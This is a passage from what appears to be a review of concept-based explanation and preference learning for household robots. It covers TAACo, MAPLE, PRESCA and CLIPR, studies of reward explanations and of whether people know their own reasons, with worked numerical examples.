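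By this standard, people can manage the ten concepts in CB-RM, the reward model by Laguna and colleagues, but not the 144 active features in a version of SARM. TAACo avoids the problem by giving a single reason, and it uses GPT-4 to determine which concepts apply.

### Explaining a reward function to a robot's teammate

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider a situation much like that of TAACo's user, in which only the person knows what they want and the robot has to learn it. The person can teach more efficiently if they know what the robot has learned so far. The robot's reward function (the formula that scores its possible actions) is a weighted sum of features, as in the additive reward models.

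One proposal is to test a person's understanding both by asking which features matter and how much, and by asking for behaviour, such as choosing the better of two routes or demonstrating the best one. In her thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) found that these abilities are distinct. For example, someone may know that a robot gives fragility a large weight and still be unable to predict how it will clear a table of glasses.

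*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) followed with experiments comparing several kinds of explanation. When reward functions had more features, people understood them less well and reported a higher workload. Giving people the reward function directly was effective at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which combine several features into one, were the next most effective and reduced the workload in complex settings.

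Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let X be the exact situation, Y its reward, and Z the group an explanation puts it in. The best grouping maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information. The first term rewards groups that are informative about the reward, and the second penalises detail. A larger β gives a simpler explanation.

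Suppose a robot can stand on four equally likely squares with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. An explanation can sort the squares into groups and report the average reward of each group. Its complexity is I(X; Z), the mutual information between the square X and its group Z. Its distortion is the average squared error from using the group averages in place of the actual rewards.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
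|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 bits | 0.26 |
| The two good squares and the two bad ones | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| Each square separately | 2 bits | 0 |

A description with two groups removes nearly all the error and is half as complex as a full description. A household robot could reduce complexity in a similar way by grouping the drill and the blender as dangerous tools.

Sanneman and colleagues tested this with 51 people on a five-by-five grid and 47 on a task with coloured samples. Participants saw heat maps with between one and eight regions. They then ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could, which received the score

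1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst)

where each R is the total reward of a path. If the best path earns 3, the worst −2 and the participant's path 2, the score is 0.8.

On a grid with random rewards, distortion correlated with the ranking score (−0.83) and the path score (−0.68), and complexity correlated with workload (0.53). When rewards changed smoothly across the grid, the correlation between complexity and workload was only 0.23 and could have been due to chance. In the colour task, more distorted explanations led to worse rankings but not clearly to worse paths, perhaps because the heat maps were harder to read.

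The ranking result follows partly from the design, because nobody can rank two squares that the heat map shows in the same colour. The path scores are better evidence, since people had to turn the explanation into a plan.

These participants learned an arbitrary reward function from scratch, so they had no preferences of their own to confuse with the robot's. TAACo users do have their own preferences. If the stated reason is noise, a user who minds noise only at night may assume the robot has learned to avoid noisy chores only at night, when it may have learned to avoid them altogether.

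### How much to leave out

The best case for incomplete explanations comes from *State2Explanation* (2023), which used concepts to explain a game-playing agent's moves. Participants played three scored games, watched the agent with or without explanations, and then played three more. In Connect 4, with 75 people split into five groups, concept explanations such as "blocks an opponent win" improved scores more than no explanation, a statement of the move alone, or numerical values for the possible moves.

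In Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft, the full explanations were much less useful. "Decreases speed" was a valid reason at almost every step, so it gave people little help in deciding what to do next. In an experiment with 105 people in seven groups, some received explanations that kept only the concepts critical at that moment and combined repeated steps into one instruction. They improved more than people who received the full explanations or none. The groups had only about 15 people each. The experiment measured how well people played, so they may have learned the game without learning to predict the agent.

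More explanation can even make people worse at predicting what an agent will do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested explanations of another game-playing agent on 124 participants in four groups. One group saw heat maps of what the agent attended to, one saw bars showing the types of reward it expected, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group that saw neither. But seeing both was mentally demanding, and in some situations that group was the worst at predicting the agent's next action.

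The drawback of short explanations is that someone has to decide what to omit. In *State2Explanation*, researchers set the cutoffs by hand after studying the agent, which would be impractical to repeat for every household. TAACo selects what to include by attention weight, which may not identify what mattered most.

An explanation may also omit the part the user needs. For the coat hook, TAACo's explanation included the damage from imprecise drilling but not the user's other reason, the danger of the drill. If both influenced the robot, a person who knew only the first might buy a drilling guide and be puzzled when the robot still would not drill. Omitting small contributions is even riskier when a developer is checking a reward model, because those contributions could include a bias towards lists or flattery.

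A sensible compromise for daily use is to give the one or two reasons that affect the output most, with the full list available on request. A counterfactual, such as "the robot would do this now if you were awake", is also brief and directly helps people predict what the robot will do. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large experiment on people working with computer agents, reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores.

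### Trust and reliance

Plausible explanations may lead people to accept a model's mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. People have found language models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong. In an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, manipulated attention weights hid the influence of gender from three graduate students. But people can find an explanation persuasive without acting on it, and three students is a very small sample.

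The newer studies don't settle the matter. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people were less confident on average with an explanation than without one in six of the eight comparisons, which is some evidence against the idea that any plausible explanation makes people more sure. None of the user studies described here compared a faithful explanation with an equally convincing unfaithful one and measured how often people followed bad recommendations.

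A physical robot may add to the problem. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) review research on robots that adapt to individuals and find mixed results on trust. Some studies found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual character or smart speaker. In healthcare, however, people trusted a robot more than a tablet and were more likely to follow its instructions. In another study, participants were more willing to keep using a robot after it failed than a speaker after it failed. Andriella and colleagues suggest that people may see personalised behaviour as intentional or caring, which could make them easier to influence. This hypothesis is plausible, but it concerns personalised robots in general, and the trust studies they cite did not test concept explanations.

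Users who know their own preferences have some protection against a robot's bad decisions, provided they learn of them in time. They have less when they are asleep or out, or when the robot gives a plausible reason for a bad choice. TAACo cited an open flame as its reason for leaving the pots and pans alone, which a user would probably question. If it had cited noise, which this user does mind, they might have accepted the explanation and found the pots still on the counter the next evening.

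## How users change the concepts

Suppose a user comes down in the morning and finds the pots still on the counter, because GPT-4 gave the pot a high score for involving an open flame. There are several things the user might tell the robot, and each should change a different part of the model:

- "A pot that's going on a shelf has nothing to do with flames." The concept's score is wrong in this case.
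- "I don't mind flames." The score may be fine, but the concept counts for too much.
- "By noisy I mean clattering, not humming." The concept has the wrong meaning for this user.
- "Put away anything except my mother's copper pans." The model needs a new concept, such as "family heirloom".

A model that makes the wrong change may still get the pots right next time, but for a reason that will cause mistakes elsewhere.

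### Adding a concept

TAACo starts with a general list of concepts, which Patel and Chernova compare to a factory setting, and adds new ones from the user's feedback. Adding a concept takes only a phrase, such as "family heirloom". GPT-4 can then rate any object on it, and the network can start by treating it like concepts with similar names. This approach works when a language model can rate objects from general knowledge, but fails when the rating depends on facts about one household, such as which pans belonged to the user's mother.

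A robot at home would also have to identify the concepts in the user's answers without a researcher's help and decide, for example, whether "makes a racket" is a new concept or another name for noise.

Some concepts have to be learned from examples. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) present PRESCA, a system for this, in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*. They tested it in a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where an agent has to deliver a ladder. The agent can make a ladder from a plank, or fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the agent has no concept of that area.

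Few random images would show the agent in the storage area, so asking the user to label them would waste a lot of time. PRESCA finds better images using a concept it already has:

1. The user tells PRESCA that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder.
2. The agent moves at random until "has a broken ladder" changes from false to true. It must have been in the storage area just before, so PRESCA has an example.
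3. Short random walks from such examples give more likely examples, and random images give likely counterexamples. The user labels these until PRESCA has at least 100 of the first kind and 200 of the second.
4. PRESCA trains a classifier on the labels and penalises the agent heavily whenever the classifier detects the storage area.

The agent then delivered the ladder and avoided the storage area on all ten maps, while an agent trained without the concept always entered it. This took 303 answers from the user. When the nearest known concept was one or two steps further away, it took 381 or 382 answers, and the user also had to mark the relevant area in 15 or 30 images.

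At three seconds each, 303 answers take about 15 minutes, which is a lot of work for one preference. PRESCA keeps the concept for later users, so the average work per person falls if others need it too. But the user in these tests was a program that never gave a wrong label. PRESCA also handles only preferences for avoiding something.

PRESCA also depends on the user to notice that a concept is missing. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, explain why this is hard for a robot to detect. When feedback doesn't fit the model, the cause could be a missing concept, a badly learned one or a mistake by the user. The existing concepts may also happen to fit the feedback. If the copper pans are also heavy, the network could learn that this user doesn't want the robot to lift heavy things. "Heavy" would then be a faithful explanation for leaving the pans alone, but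 the robot wouldn't carry heavy shopping either.

### Changing what a concept means

Patel and Chernova acknowledge that TAACo can't learn what a concept means to each user, because GPT-4's scores are the same for everyone. If a user is fussy about stews but not about baking, the network can treat the two differently only if another concept, such as "follows a fixed recipe", separates them. It might then predict the user's preferences for both chores correctly, but "particular about food" would still have the same meaning for every user.

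If the user can describe the difference, the easiest solution is a narrower concept, such as "particular about savoury cooking", which TAACo could add like any other. If not, the system can learn the meaning from examples the user has labelled. PRESCA's classifier would work for this, but Soni and colleagues share each finished concept with everyone, so later users get the first user's meaning. Sharing is fine for "storage area" but less suitable for "tidy", which users are more likely to define differently.

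*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses concept activation vectors to model what a concept means to a particular person. A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's internal representation that separates examples of a concept from other cases. Fitting the direction to one person's labels gives a personal version of the concept.

TAACo could use a simpler method with the scores it already has. When a user corrects the score for one item, it could adjust the scores of other items in proportion to their similarity to that item. Suppose GPT-4 scores both bread dough and cake batter at 0.8 for being particular about food, and the user says the concept doesn't apply to dough at all, so dough's score was 0.8 too high. If the system rates the similarity of batter and dough at 0.75, it could lower batter's score by 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, to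 0.2. Stew, with a similarity to dough of 0.1, would lose only 0.08.

The question users are asked can change what a concept means. "Does being particular about food apply to bread dough?" is about the concept, while "Should the robot make the bread?" is about the recommendation. If the system adjusts the score using answers to the second question, "particular about food" will gradually come to mean "things this user wants to do", which is leakage.

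Asking for numbers is also unreliable, because people give imprecise ones. Bobu and Peng recommend inputs such as a feature trace, in which the person guides the robot from a situation where the concept applies strongly to one where it doesn't. For closeness to a laptop, the person could move the robot's arm slowly away from the laptop.

### Changing how much a concept counts

Most methods for learning from feedback leave the concepts alone and change their weights. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, do this with both comparisons and written comments. MAPLE scores each option, such as a driving route, with a weighted sum of concepts. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, which it updates as follows:

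P(weights | choices, words) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights | words)

The first factor is the Bradley–Terry formula. The second comes from a language model that reads the user's comments and proposes several sets of weights. Other sets are less probable the further they are from these proposals.

In an example update with invented numbers, route A scores 3 for safety and 1 for speed, and route B scores 1 for safety and 3 for speed. The user has asked for a fairly safe route and now chooses A.

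| Weights (safety, speed) | Probability from the user's words | Chance of choosing A | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 50% | 77% | 0.384 | 66% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 0.150 | 26% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 20% | 23% | 0.046 | 8% |

With the first set of weights, A gets 2.6 and B gets 1.4, so the probability of choosing A is σ(1.2), or 77%. Suppose the user adds, "A looks safer", and the language model changes its estimates to 70%, 20% and 10%. The first set's updated probability then rises from 66% to 81%, although the user's choice is the same. The added reason saves the user many comparisons if it is true, but otherwise makes the model less accurate.

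After five comparisons, a method that learned from choices alone predicted 79% of simulated users' preferences between routes, while MAPLE predicted 85% to 88%, depending on the language model. In a simulated home, the choices-only method predicted 82% and MAPLE predicted 83% to 92%. MAPLE's advantage on the routes shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

A method could predict preferences well and still learn the wrong weights. In the simulated home, the method without words predicted choices fairly well after 30 comparisons, but its weights were still badly wrong. MAPLE had a similar problem when it used GPT-4o-mini, which badly misjudged the weights for some instructions. MAPLE still predicted 83% of preferences correctly, but behaviour planned with its weights was much worse than behaviour planned without any words.

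In the home, the simulated users always named the concept that had most influenced their choice, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people give the wrong reason.

### Learning from what people leave out

The reason someone gives for a choice may also show what didn't matter to them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume that any feature a person leaves out is irrelevant to that choice. For example, someone who chooses between two mushrooms and mentions only colour and shape should make the same choice if the mushrooms' weights were swapped.

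The system therefore creates new training pairs by swapping the values of unmentioned features between the two options. Suppose a user prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The system adds a pair in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). The preferred option has 1 less of the second feature in the original pair and 1 more in the new pair. Any weight on that feature improves the model's fit to one pair but worsens its fit to the other by more, so training pushes the weight towards zero. If the user mentions two of six features, one comparison can produce 15 extra pairs.

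The method learned accurate weights from fewer comparisons than training on choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered. In a study with 36 people, it did so without significantly increasing frustration or time. But the researchers told participants which preferences to express, so the study doesn't show whether people know their own preferences.

The main risk is that users leave out things that seem obvious to them. Someone who asks the robot not to drill because guests are present probably still wants it to drill carefully after they leave. TAACo's explanation loss penalises attention to inputs the user didn't name, which amounts to assuming that those inputs don't matter. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk by swapping only the feature's values in the current pair, without assuming that the feature never matters.

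People can also reveal what matters without giving a reason. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a person guides a robot to throw away a can. The robot walks over a shirt on the floor but goes around a drill, a difference the instruction doesn't explain. GPT-4 receives descriptions of both scenes and suggests preferences that would explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics, with a probability for each. If no preference is clearly the most likely, the robot asks the user. GPT-4 then selects the objects that matter, and the robot ignores the rest.

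A real robot trained this way also avoided a laptop, which it had not encountered in training. But a drill is both sharp and electronic, so GPT-4 could have produced a wrong guess with equal confidence. In simulation, the method's success rate was significantly higher in four of nine tasks. Twelve participants found describing a preference in words much less effort than selecting the relevant features from a list.

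### Turning comments into rules

Two systems from 2026 turn users' comments into rules that the users can read. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with ten adults with paralysis, for whom long questionnaires can be exhausting. Participants watched videos of a robot helping in a kitchen and commented freely. A language model turned their comments into decision trees for the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it notifies the user.

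Commenting took about six minutes. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons, and participants completed only about 41 in half an hour. A questionnaire took only about four minutes, but researchers have to write a new one for each new ability of the robot. Shankar and colleagues did not test whether comments led to better behaviour than the other methods.

One of the rules keeps the robot at a medium distance by default, and further away when it approaches the user's side. The robot would carry out this part exactly as written, so it is a faithful explanation of the distance the robot keeps. The language model also adds a reason, that the user felt uncomfortable because of a stroke. The robot doesn't use this reason, so the reason could be wrong without affecting the robot's behaviour.

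*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which interviews the user and writes a list of rules such as "Always serve drinks cold." A language model reads the list whenever it makes a decision. If accuracy drops unusually far, CLIPR can ask another question and propose a change to the rules. It accepts the change only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last change.

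This check tests what people say against the choices they make. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, CLIPR accepted 8 of 33 proposed changes, and the check improved accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The check can still accept a false rule about coffee if nobody has asked for coffee yet.

In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time in familiar situations, compared with 69.5% for a system that kept the conversation without turning it into rules and 61.4% for one that learned from corrections. In unfamiliar situations, CLIPR and the system that kept the conversation were nearly equal, at 87.3% and 85.3%.

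All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. This shows that users find the rules plausible, though Hyk and Saisubramanian take it as validation. The rules as a whole affect the model's decisions, since they raised accuracy from 50.3% to 83.3% on one set of kitchen tasks, but a language model can follow some rules and ignore others. One could check whether a rule explains a particular decision by deleting it and running the model again.

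### Correcting a single score

Patel and Chernova corrected TAACo's scores only afterwards, to estimate how accurate it could be with better scores. In principle, a user could correct a score while the robot waits, by setting the pot's open-flame score to 0 and having TAACo decide again.

Correcting the pot's score alone might not change the decision, because the chore also involves pans, and GPT-4 probably gave them a similar score. The system also has to decide how long the correction lasts. If it replaced the stored score for "pot", a pot on a lit stove would also get 0, which could be dangerous. It would be safer to store the correction with this chore and ask before applying it to others.

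Users may also change a score that was already accurate. Someone who wants the pots put away could lower the noise score until the robot does it, even though arranging pots is noisy. The robot would then do what the user wants this time, but the score would no longer measure noise.

An interface could prevent this by asking "Is this noisy?" and "Does that matter here?" separately. The first answer would change the score, and the second would change the weight. If the user agrees with every score and weight but the decision is still wrong, the model probably lacks a concept.

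### Do people know their own reasons?

This depends on people giving accurate reasons. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in a classic paper that people are often unaware of what influenced their choices and make up explanations afterwards. Recent experiments have had mixed results.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging evidence in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they weren't simply inferring their reasons from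 their behaviour.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found less self-knowledge when people chose between imaginary schools. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Measurement error explains only part of the gap, since simulated people with perfect self-knowledge scored 0.79 in the first study. In 16% to 21% of decisions, the two sets of weights pointed to different schools.

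These results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across the nine attributes, so people scored well if they knew which attributes they cared about most. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation for each attribute across people, which tests whether, for example, those who say they care most about graduation rates do care more about them than other people do. Their participants also made only 14 choices each, so the estimated weights were less precise.

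A robot that serves one user mainly needs to know which concepts matter most to that person, so the first kind of accuracy is more relevant. But both studies gave participants a list of attributes, while TAACo's users had to think of their own reasons, for chores they were only imagining, and may have missed some.

### When an explanation only sounds like the user

In MAPLE and in the decision trees, feedback changes the weights or rules that produce the decision. An explanation read directly from those weights or rules remains faithful, and if the reasons people give are accurate, it should also come to resemble them. TAACo's explanation loss trains attention weights that the network can partly bypass, so the explanation can move closer to the user's reasons even if the decision doesn't rely on them more.

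The difference shows up when people's words and choices conflict. In the two-route example, a new user might say that safety matters most, so the three sets of weights start with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, but then choose the faster route three times in a row. If the estimates from the user's words stay the same, the probability of the set that favours speed rises from 10% to 57%, and the probability of the set that favours safety falls from 70% to 11%.

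MAPLE's explanation would now be that speed matters more. The user might disagree, but the explanation would be faithful to the model, and they might learn something from it about their own choices. A system trained mainly to repeat people's reasons would keep giving safety as the reason, even if it had learned to recommend fast routes. Cases like this are therefore good tests of whether feedback has changed the decision or only the explanation.

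A user's choices shouldn't necessarily override their stated preferences. Someone on a diet may ask for healthy snacks and then accept biscuits every evening. CLIPR's check would favour a rule that predicts the biscuits, but the user may want help sticking to the diet. The choices alone don't show which the user wants, so the robot should point out the conflict and ask.
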